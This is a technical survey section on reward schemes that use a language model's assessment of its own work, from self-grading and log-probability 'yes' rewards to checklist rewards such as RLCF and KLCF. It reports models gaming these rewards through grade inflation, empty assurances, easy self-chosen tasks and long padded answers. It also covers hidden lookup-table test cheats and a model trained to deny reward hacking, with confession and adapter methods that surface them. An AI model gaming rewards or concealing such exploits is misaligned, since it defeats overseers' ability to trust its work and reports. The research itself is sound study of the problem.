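A developer can also base the reward on the model's assessment of its own work. The assessment may be a grade, a yes-or-no answer, a list of satisfied criteria or an admission of fault. This approach is inexpensive, and the model may have information about how it produced an answer that no outside reader has. But the model can learn to grade itself generously. This risk depends on how much control the model has over its reward, so the methods below are ordered roughly from full control to very little.

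### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the extreme case. The policy writes an answer and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is $g$. They prove that the best policy under this rule always gives itself full marks:

1. The highest possible reward is 1, and the policy can get it at every step by writing $g = 1$.
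2. Honest grading earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1 because the model's work is imperfect.
3. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Full marks at every step add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest total available.
4. One honest step followed by full marks forever adds up to at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$.
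5. Each honest step therefore costs at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is always more than zero.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, the two totals are 10 and 9.8.

The argument has three conditions: the policy can influence how its reward is measured, it keeps this ability throughout training, and, for a sustained period, using the ability yields more reward than doing the task honestly. The argument describes the optimal policy but does not show that training will find it. It also does not imply that the policy will do the task badly, because the reward does not distinguish nonsense from a good answer when both receive full marks.

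Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three reward schemes. In the control runs, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" runs, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the self-grading runs, the model's grade of its own answer was used as the reward.

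When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control runs. Grade inflation, the gap between grade and accuracy, was about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, as one would expect if the reward is unrelated to correctness rather than higher for wrong answers.

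When the grade had no effect on the reward, the model was still overconfident on summaries, with a gap of about 0.55, but the gap was close to zero or negative on the other tasks. Some of the 0.55 may come from mismatched scales. ROUGE, the accuracy measure for summaries, counts words shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary seldom scores close to 1. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is more informative because the self-grading and honest runs used the same prompts and differed only in what the grade controlled.

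### Rewarding a likely "yes"

In the self-grading runs, the update reinforced the grade's own tokens, so the policy could learn directly to write a higher number. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, remove that shortcut. Their method, RLME, shows a finished solution to an evaluator, which can be the policy itself, and poses a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log-probability that the evaluator replies "yes". With several evaluators $j$ and questions $k$, weighted by $v_j$ and $w_k$, it becomes

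$$r = \sum_{j,k} v_j\,w_k \log p_{j,k}$$

Each $p_{j,k}$ measures how likely evaluator $j$ is to give the desired reply to question $k$. The update reinforces only the solution's tokens, so the policy now has to write solutions that make "yes" likely rather than just write "yes" itself.

This worked well at first. Qwen3-4B-Base began at roughly 30% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and passed 90% when trained with itself as the evaluator. Its learning curve closely followed that of a model trained on the true answers. A frozen copy of the starting model did about as well as an evaluator that changed with the policy.

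With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of empty assurances, such as the claim that their answer was "the only logical conclusion", or repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked. Averaging the replies of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the fall in accuracy, because the policy learned wording that most of them accepted.

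A small amount of outside evidence helped. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly at 1%, or about one prompt per batch of 96. The reward's logarithm may explain why so few true answers were enough. Cutting the probability of "yes" from 50% to 0.1% lowers the reward by about 6.2, while raising it from 50% to 99% adds only about 0.7. An empty phrase that slightly raises the reward on most problems can therefore lower it much more on the few where the true answer in the prompt shows the response is wrong.

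Rentschler and Roberts also ran two tests that bear on faithfulness. In one, they trained models on problems that included the true answer, then replaced that answer with a random one at test time. Models trained on true answers or on the question "Is the answer correct?" learned to justify whatever answer they received. A third model, trained on a question about whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even an incorrect one, solved over 80% of the test problems despite the false answers. Because the test changes the prompt and observes the result, it doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion. It shows that the third model stopped relying on the supplied answer, but it doesn't show whether a model that did rely on one would disclose it.

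The other test measured faithfulness to a source. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions, rewarding answers that matched the reference. A second version also received a reward when the evaluator judged that the passage supported the answer. They then tested whether each model would answer from the passage on FaithEval-Counterfactual, a benchmark whose passages contradict common knowledge. The untrained model scored 28.2%, the model rewarded only for matching the reference scored 61.8%, and the model with both rewards scored 70.4%. The second reward added 26 correct answers out of 300.

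The extra reward lowered average accuracy on the ordinary reading questions from 62.1% to 57.0%. Nearly two thirds of that loss came from one of the eight datasets, DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the passage supports the answer without stating it. An evaluator that looks for a matching statement could mark such answers as unsupported. That would explain the loss, but the researchers did not test it.

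### Agreement among the model's own judgments

In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) aim to train a model to recognise what it can and cannot do. The model itself proposes a task that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges the task's feasibility eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that match the majority. If six of the eight judgments are "feasible", the reward is 0.75.

Like the majority vote over answers, this reward is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. It also has a new loophole, because the policy can propose tasks with obvious verdicts. Kale and Dhami saw this during training, when the models drifted towards tasks that were far too easy or far too complex, and towards wording that reliably produced agreement. For example, a text-only model will always agree with itself that it can't generate a video. The researchers responded with filters that remove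 near-duplicates, odd phrasing and tasks containing words such as "image" or "video". These filters block the tricks the researchers had noticed, but any others would still be rewarded.

The reported gains of up to 28% are relative. On a test in which the model generates tasks and then checks its own verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33.6% to 43.0% after 30 rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B from 39.2% to 48.3%. The test is so similar to the reward that a model could improve on both just by choosing clearer cases.

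SelfAware, an external set of answerable and unanswerable questions, provides better evidence. Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. However, SelfAware gives each question the same label for every model, so a higher score shows that a model has become better at recognising questions nobody can answer, which is only part of knowing its own limits.

### Grading against someone else's checklist

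A checklist written in advance takes the choice of criteria away from the policy. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy answers, then judges separately whether its answer meets each criterion. If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, the reward is

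$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{criterion } i \text{ met}]}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Points can be negative for things an answer should avoid. If the criteria are worth 5, 3, 2 and −4 points and an answer meets all except the one worth 2, it scores $(5+3-4)/10 = 0.4$.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hardest, with GPT-4.1 as the final judge. The untrained model scored 0.147. Training with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as the grader raised the score to 0.446. When the model instead graded itself as it trained, it scored 0.486 or 0.500, depending on how much randomness its grading allowed. Self-grading also needed half as many GPUs as using the frozen grader.

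This comparison needs an outside judge because weaker graders were more lenient. Before training, the same model scored 0.288 when it graded itself, 0.250 when the larger Kimi-K2 graded it, and 0.147 when GPT-4.1, the strongest grader, graded it. The self-assigned score was nearly double the one from GPT-4.1.

The policy did not become more lenient the way Llama did with its summaries, partly because the update reinforced the answer and not the verdicts. The criteria were also specific and numerous, averaging 11 per conversation, and the policy couldn't replace them with easier ones. Its agreement with physicians on whether an answer met a criterion did not decline during training.

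As a side effect, answers grew until they reached the length limit, and their communication quality fell as they became less concise and readable. The benchmark also measures many qualities of medical answers, so the total could rise because answers cover more points rather than because they make fewer unsupported statements.

### When the policy writes the checklist

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, reverse the division of labor. The policy writes a checklist and then an answer, and a separate verifier decides which criteria the answer meets. The reward for a complete output is

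$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{gold}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{gold}}$ is the weighted share of a reference checklist that the answer satisfies and $R_{\text{self}}$ is the same share for the policy's own checklist.

The policy could get a perfect $R_{\text{self}}$ by writing one trivial criterion, such as "The answer is in English." To prevent this, the format reward depends on the number of criteria $n$. If the output has the required structure, it is

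$$R_{\text{format}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|n-10|}{5}\right)$$

Ten criteria earn the full format reward and five or fewer earn nothing, regardless of difficulty. Suppose all criteria carry equal weight. A list of ten demanding criteria, seven of them met, earns $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55$ from the last two terms. Two trivial criteria earn 0.50, so the format reward removes the advantage of a short trivial list. But ten trivial criteria earn 0.70, more than either. Only the reference checklist counteracts this, and it evaluates the answer rather than the policy's list.

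Removing the count term and retraining shortened the average list on EvalAgent, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, from 8.3 criteria to 4.5 and lowered the score from 50.1% to 45.6%. The remaining criteria tended to each combine several requirements. On two benchmarks with explicit instructions, the lists also got shorter, but scores barely changed.

Surprisingly, a model trained without the reference checklist did well, averaging 57.2% on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 56.8% with only the reference checklist and 57.9% with both. A similar model that reasoned freely, without writing a checklist, averaged 54.0% after training on the reference checklist.

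The self-written lists nevertheless got worse as standards for judging other answers. Yu and colleagues gave a judge lists from different models and measured how often the judge picked the better response. It did so 74.6% of the time with lists from the model trained on reference checklists, 71.7% with lists from the model before reinforcement learning, and 68.1% with lists from the model trained only on its own lists. That last model had learned to write lists that either helped it answer or were easy for it to satisfy, and the benchmark scores are not enough to determine which.

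Yu and colleagues attribute the benefit of the self-written checklist to greater consistency between the list and the answer, but their figures only weakly support this. Across two benchmarks, training on the reference checklist alone, which does not reward consistency, raised it by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 12.7 for training on the policy's own list.

### Checking the assessment against outside evidence

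So far, a favorable assessment has always raised the reward. An alternative is to reward an accurate assessment, favorable or not. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, rewards a model that writes proofs when its evaluation of its own proof matches a verifier's. In simplified form, a reward of this kind is

$$R = a\,s + b\,\bigl(1 - |\hat{s} - s|\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $\hat{s}$ is the policy's own score, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. With illustrative weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the incentives compare as follows with those of pure self-grading:

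| Proof | Policy's own score | Reward if the grade is the reward | Reward if a verifier checks the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A false claim of success now receives a lower reward than an admission of failure, and only a correct proof with an accurate score receives the maximum. This also encourages a policy that can detect its mistakes to fix them before it submits the proof.

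The exact formula affects whether the policy should express doubt. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that its proof is right. Under the absolute difference above, reporting 0.7 gives an expected accuracy score of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, while reporting 1 gives 0.70, so the policy gains by overstating its confidence. If the formula squares the difference, reporting 0.7 gives 0.79 and reporting 1 still gives 0.70, so the honest report scores higher. The squared version is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report maximizes the expected score.

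Neither version corrects the verifier's errors. If the verifier regularly misses a certain gap in a proof, the policy earns more reward for repeating that mistake than for reporting the gap. The policy learns to predict the verifier's judgment, which matches an honest assessment only where the verifier is right.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, avoid scoring the verdict and score what happens after it. Their agent searches for documents and answers a question. The same model then reviews the whole search in a fresh context, lists what the question requires, and decides whether the evidence is complete. If it isn't, the review goes back to the agent, which searches again. For a search with $n$ reviews, the reward is

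$$R = r_{\text{final}} \cdot 0.8^{\,n-1} + 0.5\,r_{\text{assess}}$$

The first term rewards a correct final answer but shrinks with each extra review. The second depends on how the answer changed:

| Answer before → after the review | $r_{\text{assess}}$ |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1.0 |
| Right → right | 1.0 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | −2.0 |

The agent earns no more for repairing an answer than for leaving a correct one alone, which removes a reason to make deliberate mistakes and then fix them. If a correct final answer is worth 1, a search that gets it right with one review receives 1.5, while one that needs two reviews and earns the full assessment reward receives 1.3. But the formula rewards accurate assessments only insofar as they help, so it gives the same −0.1 to a false "complete" and to an accurate "incomplete" that the agent then fails to act on.

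The method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B across ten question-answering benchmarks to 42.9%, compared with 34.5% for the best competing search agent trained on the same data. When Lee and colleagues kept the reviews but removed the penalty and the assessment reward, performance peaked midway through training and then fell sharply. Reducing the assessment reward's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 also led to a late drop, from 55.5% to 42.6% on validation questions. The full version searched more widely and found more relevant documents, which should help the agent give supported answers, but the main benchmarks measured only whether the answers were right.

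The assessment can also influence training without earning reward. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the policy predict whether its answer will succeed, then compare the prediction with the verifier's outcome. When the two disagree, the update from that rollout counts up to three times as much, depending on the setting. The prediction cannot turn a bad outcome into a good one, so the policy gets no direct reward for overrating its answers.

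On science questions, the share of predicted successes that were actually failures was 34.2% at the end of ordinary training and between 20.9% and 24.9% with this method. But giving extra weight to all failures, whatever the policy had predicted, reduced the share to 25.0%. On tool use, the final share was between 33.6% and 38.2% with the method, 39.3% with extra weight on failures, and 36.3% with extra weight on random rollouts. The method's best settings helped, but much of the improvement on science questions came from learning more from failures in general.

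### Separating honesty from the task reward

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's confessions method (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer and receives an honesty reward that does not depend on how well it did the task. The trained models seldom failed to report misbehavior.

Suppose a coding model passes its tests by storing the expected results in a lookup table. If one grader scores everything and withdraws the reward when it reads an admission, the model earns 1 for hiding the trick and 0 for admitting it. If the code and the confession are rewarded separately, the code earns 1 in either case. The confession earns another 1 if it mentions the table and 0 if it denies it, so the model earns more in total by admitting the trick.

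The two rewards must also apply to different parts of the output. If training applied their sum to every token, it would reward the code for being easy to confess to as well as for passing the tests. A policy could then learn to cheat in ways it can easily describe.

Separating the rewards removes the model's incentive to hide cheating but doesn't stop it from having a reason to cheat. The model with the lookup table earns 2 if it confesses, the same as if it had solved the problem and truthfully reported that. Confessions are therefore most useful for monitoring, and a developer who later penalizes the behavior they reveal would restore the incentive to hide it.

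The honesty reward also needs a judge that can tell whether a confession is true. A judge can check a claim about a lookup table against the code, but nothing visible lets it check a claim about why the model chose an answer, so it may reward confessions that merely sound candid. Even a model with no incentive to lie may not know what influenced it. Similarly, in Africa and Ting's honest runs, disconnecting the grade from the reward removed the pressure to inflate it but did not push the model to grade accurately. They add that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it realised that the grades could affect whether people trust or deploy it.

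Dietz and colleagues point out that confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's answers, so it could in principle affect those answers. They put the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers and switches on afterwards, so training the reviewer cannot change the answers. The reviewer learned from example reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seen how the model responded with and without an instruction designed to encourage misbehavior.

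They tested the adapter on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a supposed preference for mentioning country populations, and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, this model never admitted to the behavior. With it, the reviewer flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B flagged only 46.1% of the responses that exploited a quirk. A reviewer whose training left out every topic related to reward hacking did about as well as the best reviewer.

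This is the strongest evidence here that a model can report something about itself that an outside reader would miss. It calls for some caution because the researchers trained each version once and reported the best of two to four prompts. The most accurate reviewers also reread the response with the adapter on, so their internal states differed slightly from those the original model had when writing it. Versions that kept the original states intact had overall accuracies of 84.8% and 87.3%, compared with 96.0%.

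### Should self-consistency be a goal?

All these methods try to make a model's behavior and its account of that behavior agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should pursue this kind of consistency deliberately and much more widely. Ordinary training scores one output at a time, but some failures appear only when several outputs are compared. For example, if a model agrees with whatever its user believes, two users with opposite opinions may ask it the same question and get opposite answers, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

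They propose adding a term that scores related outputs together:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training objective, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related prompts, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's outputs. In the simplest case, $\phi$ is 0 if the outputs have the required relationship and −1 if they don't. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of consistency. For sycophancy, the prompts would differ only in the user's stated opinion, and the outputs would need to have the same meaning. For reasoning faithfulness, the second prompt would change something presented as decisive in the model's reasoning, and the answer would need to change accordingly. Many of the causal tests described earlier fit this template.

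One argument for the proposal is that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a correct one, so a model can do much of the checking and developers need fewer labels. Pres and colleagues also hope that training on many kinds of consistency would teach models to be consistent in general, much as training on varied instructions teaches them to follow new ones, but they do not test this.

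They acknowledge that a model could satisfy the consistency term by giving answers too cautious to contradict one another, so they keep the usual objective. They also accept that enforcing consistency may reduce performance where a model should adapt to context. Some of their examples still need outside evidence. For instance, checking whether a model that reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time requires knowing the correct answers.

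As with rewards based on causal tests, training can change either the model's account of its behavior or the behavior itself. Pres and colleagues call these self-description and self-alignment, and expect progress on one to help the other. But a model can also satisfy a constraint on its outputs with a consistent falsehood, such as by giving the same respectable reason for every biased answer.

Africa and Mani (2026) provide the main evidence against treating consistency as harmless in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open-weight models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, all using fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and measured the misbehavior again. Five methods had the model produce its own training examples, for instance by choosing its most confident answer or revising a draft. The other two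 trained the model to respond to a prompt with a biasing cue as it would without the cue.

The effect depended on the behavior. Across all seven methods, models exploited flaws in a reward less often in 63% of runs, and broad misbehavior resulting from narrow training became less common in 72%. Sycophancy declined in only 25% of runs and usually got worse. Reliance on accidental patterns in the data increased about as often as it decreased.

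Even the two methods designed to remove the influence of cues increased sycophancy, by averages of 10.0 and 18.8 percentage points. The models were already sycophantic, so the cue-free answers used as the standard often contained the behavior that training was supposed to remove. In earlier work, these methods reduced sycophancy, but the models' cue-free answers were mostly sound.

Africa and Mani first considered a simple explanation, that picking the highest-scoring of several answers increases a fault that tends to score well and reduces one that tends to score badly. If 30% of answers are sycophantic and these always score highest, picking the best of four raises the rate to $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$. If they always score lowest, the rate falls to $0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$. In most of the experiments, however, scores had little connection with misbehavior, and choosing among more answers often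 made no consistent difference.

In a control experiment, fine-tuning a model on one of its own plain answers per prompt, with no scoring or revision, also reduced reward exploitation but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Training a model on its own outputs therefore seems to weaken some faults, while selecting and revising those outputs seems to strengthen sycophancy. The researchers suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit. Sycophantic answers followed much the same template of validation and praise, whereas attempts to exploit a reward varied widely.

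These faults were artificial, the models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and language models judged many of the outcomes. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but had almost no net effect (−0.2 points) in versions already trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before training for consistency, and testing for them again afterwards.

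## How a checklist becomes a reward

A checklist replaces one broad question, such as whether a summary is good, with several narrow ones that a verifier can answer separately. Turning the list into a reward takes four steps:

1. Someone writes criteria for the prompt. Physicians wrote the lists for HealthBench, but for large training sets a language model usually does it.
2. The writer gives each criterion a weight. Criteria with positive weights describe what the output should do, and those with negative weights describe faults.
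3. The verifier decides whether each criterion holds for a given rollout.
4. The training code combines the verdicts into one number.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some HealthBench criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct advice on relieving the strain and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it doesn't recommend seeking professional help when symptoms such as numbness develop.

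### Combining the verdicts

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rollout therefore gains points for each desired property it has and each fault it avoids.

Suppose an article reports that a bridge has closed, that repairs will take six weeks and that buses will take a detour, but doesn't say what damaged the bridge. The checklist for a summary gives 4, 3 and 3 points for the three facts and −5 for stating a cause. The table compares the formula with two alternatives. HealthBench subtracts the points for faults and divides by the positive points alone. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto, so a confirmed fault cancels the credit for everything else.

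| Summary | Formula above | Divided by positive points | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three facts and an invented cause | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First two facts only | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| None of the facts | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Only an invented cause | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The first two columns have the same effect under GRPO. For any one prompt, each column is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, and the advantage formula removes both the shift and the scale. This stops being true if negative scores are raised to 0, as HealthBench usually does. The last two summaries then tie, so the policy gets no extra reward for dropping the invented cause. The veto makes a larger difference, because no number of correct facts can make up for the fault.

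Without a veto, the negative weight determines how many facts it takes to offset an unsupported claim. At −5, the invented cause subtracts more than any single fact adds. At −2, the summary with all three facts and the invented cause would score 0.83 under the first formula, higher than the honest two-fact summary at 0.75. A policy could then raise its reward by adding a sentence that combined the third fact with an invented cause.

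### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known version of this pipeline, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which is designed to make models follow instructions. Each checklist item is a yes-or-no question, and a response should be acceptable only if every answer is yes.

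"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" compares two ways of writing the checklists. In the direct method, a model reads the instruction and lists its requirements, but the list often just repeats the instruction. In the candidate-based method, four small models first write responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways a response could fail and rates the importance of each item from 0 to 100.

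When the researchers compared lists for 50 instructions by hand, they preferred the candidate-based list 56% of the time and the direct one 38% of the time. The clearest advantage of the candidate-based lists was that their items more often tested only one thing (90% compared with 68%). It is less clear which method produces more comprehensive lists, because the researchers favored the candidate-based ones but GPT-4o favored the direct ones when it judged 500 instructions.

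Viswanathan and colleagues then built candidate-based lists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They turned the lists into training data as follows:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the code averages the scores.
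3. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, the code runs one. A pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the code averages this with the judge's score.
4. The code takes the weighted average over all items. It keeps the 40% of pairs whose responses differ most on at least one item, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the higher-scoring response.

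The checklist score is used only to select the pairs and to rank the two responses in each. Despite the method's name, it is not used as a reward during sampling.

One example shows why the separate scores help. The instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. A judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a good translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, the judge gave the good translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The checking program passed both, so it would have been a poor substitute for the judge here.

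The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are ordinary reward models, which learn from human or synthetic preferences to give each response a single score. The last column uses the same 72-billion-parameter judge and the same number of scores (25) as RLCF, but no checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | RLCF | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
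| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |

RLCF was the only method that improved all five scores. Given the last column, the gains are unlikely to have come simply from a strong judge. The source of the checklist also mattered. With direct checklists, the model scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly worse than before training, and 72.8 on FollowBench.

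Skywork did better than RLCF on both benchmarks of general requests, slightly on Arena-Hard and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Correcting for response length roughly halved the AlpacaEval gap, to 41.5 against 37.1. ArmoRM was slightly ahead of RLCF on AlpacaEval but behind it on Arena-Hard. Both reward models were generally better than the checklist score at RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. The largest gap was on safety, where the checklist score was right 71.4% of the time and the reward models over 90%. A checklist derived from an instruction represents what the user asked for well, but it can easily miss qualities the instruction doesn't mention.

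Judging took the most compute. Collecting 25 scores per item took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores took 40 hours and gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but on FollowBench the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 scores.

### Describing the answer instead of giving it

In early RLCF experiments, models sometimes produced an overview of a response instead of the response. For example, a model asked for a cover letter might describe one that opens politely, covers the applicant's experience and ends with a request for an interview. A judge checking for those elements could find them all, even though the model hadn't written the letter.

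Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. A response meets it if it addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested a similar remedy under GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and added the same two criteria to every checklist, that every part of the response be necessary and that every claim be correct. GPT-5.4, which had no role in training, graded the results. Recall is the weighted share of the checklist that the response covers, and precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct.

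| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% |
| Checklist only | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| With universal criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% |
| With heavier weights on faults | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| With a separate precision score | 32.5% | 53.2% |

The ordinary checklist reward made responses nearly four times as long, and the universal criteria barely helped, probably because they are only two items on a long list. If ten other items carry the same weight, a response that fails both universal criteria can still score 83%. Each criterion also gets a single verdict for the whole response, so once one sentence of padding fails it, more padding doesn't lower the score further.

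The last row uses Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, which checks the response sentence by sentence. It combines precision $P$ and recall $C$ in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a padded response that covers the whole checklist but has a precision of 0.2 scores 0.33, whereas a simple average of precision and recall would give it 0.6. Values of $\beta$ above 1 put more weight on recall.

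### Rubrics as Rewards

In the same month as RLCF, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used checklists directly as rewards for GRPO. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), both methods write one fixed list per prompt and differ mainly in how they use the score.

For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In the explicit version of the reward, each criterion gets a separate verdict, and the code adds up the verdicts using weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In the implicit version, a judge reads the whole list and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10.

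The implicit version did best, with a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over a judge that rated responses without a list. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench grades, so some of that gain may reflect what GPT-4o-mini tends to rate highly. The relative improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, was smaller at 7%, but the test is multiple-choice, so its scores don't depend on a judge's ratings. The implicit version also loses a practical benefit of checklists, since the training code no longer records which criterion raised or lowered the reward.

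The quality of the lists depended on the quality of the reference answers. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, models trained with lists based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for lists written without them and 34.8% for lists written by physicians. To check the lists, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives instructions to merge lists from several models, keep only items that most of them include, and treat any essential item that the reference answer fails as an error in the list.

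Pitfall criteria are the natural place to penalize unsupported claims, but removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make. That would also explain why Ryu and colleagues saw no gain from giving faults more weight.

The sign of a pitfall's weight can also make the reward wrong. One published checklist, for a question about boric acid, gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. Taken literally, this penalizes answers that avoid the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues prevented this in training by wording pitfalls as things to avoid and giving them a positive weight.

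### A checklist of verified facts

RLCF and Rubrics as Rewards aim at general quality. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a checklist specifically for factual faithfulness. Their method, KLCF, trains models to answer factual questions at length without consulting documents. It prepares the list before training:

1. The base model, which is the policy before any training, answers each question eight times.
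2. A second model splits the answers into separate claims.
3. A verifier compares each claim with passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and marks it as supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims become the checklist, after the removal of duplicates and unimportant items. For Qwen2.5-14B, an average of 38 supported claims became 11 items.

During training, another model compares each answer with the list and counts the items that the answer states correctly ($N_{\text{con}}$), contradicts ($N_{\text{contra}}$) or omits ($N_{\text{miss}}$). Two rewards follow:

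$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}} + N_{\text{contra}} + N_{\text{miss}}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}} + N_{\text{contra}}}$$

Neither reward is affected by a false claim about something that isn't on the list. Li and colleagues therefore trained a truthfulness model on the supported and refuted claims from step 3. It gives every claim $c$ in the answer a score $s(c)$ between 0 and 1 without searching for evidence, and the third reward is the average over the set of claims $C$:

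$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(c)$$

The best mix for Qwen2.5-14B weighted recall and precision at ¼ each and truthfulness at ½. Smaller terms rewarded general quality and penalized excessive length and bad formatting.

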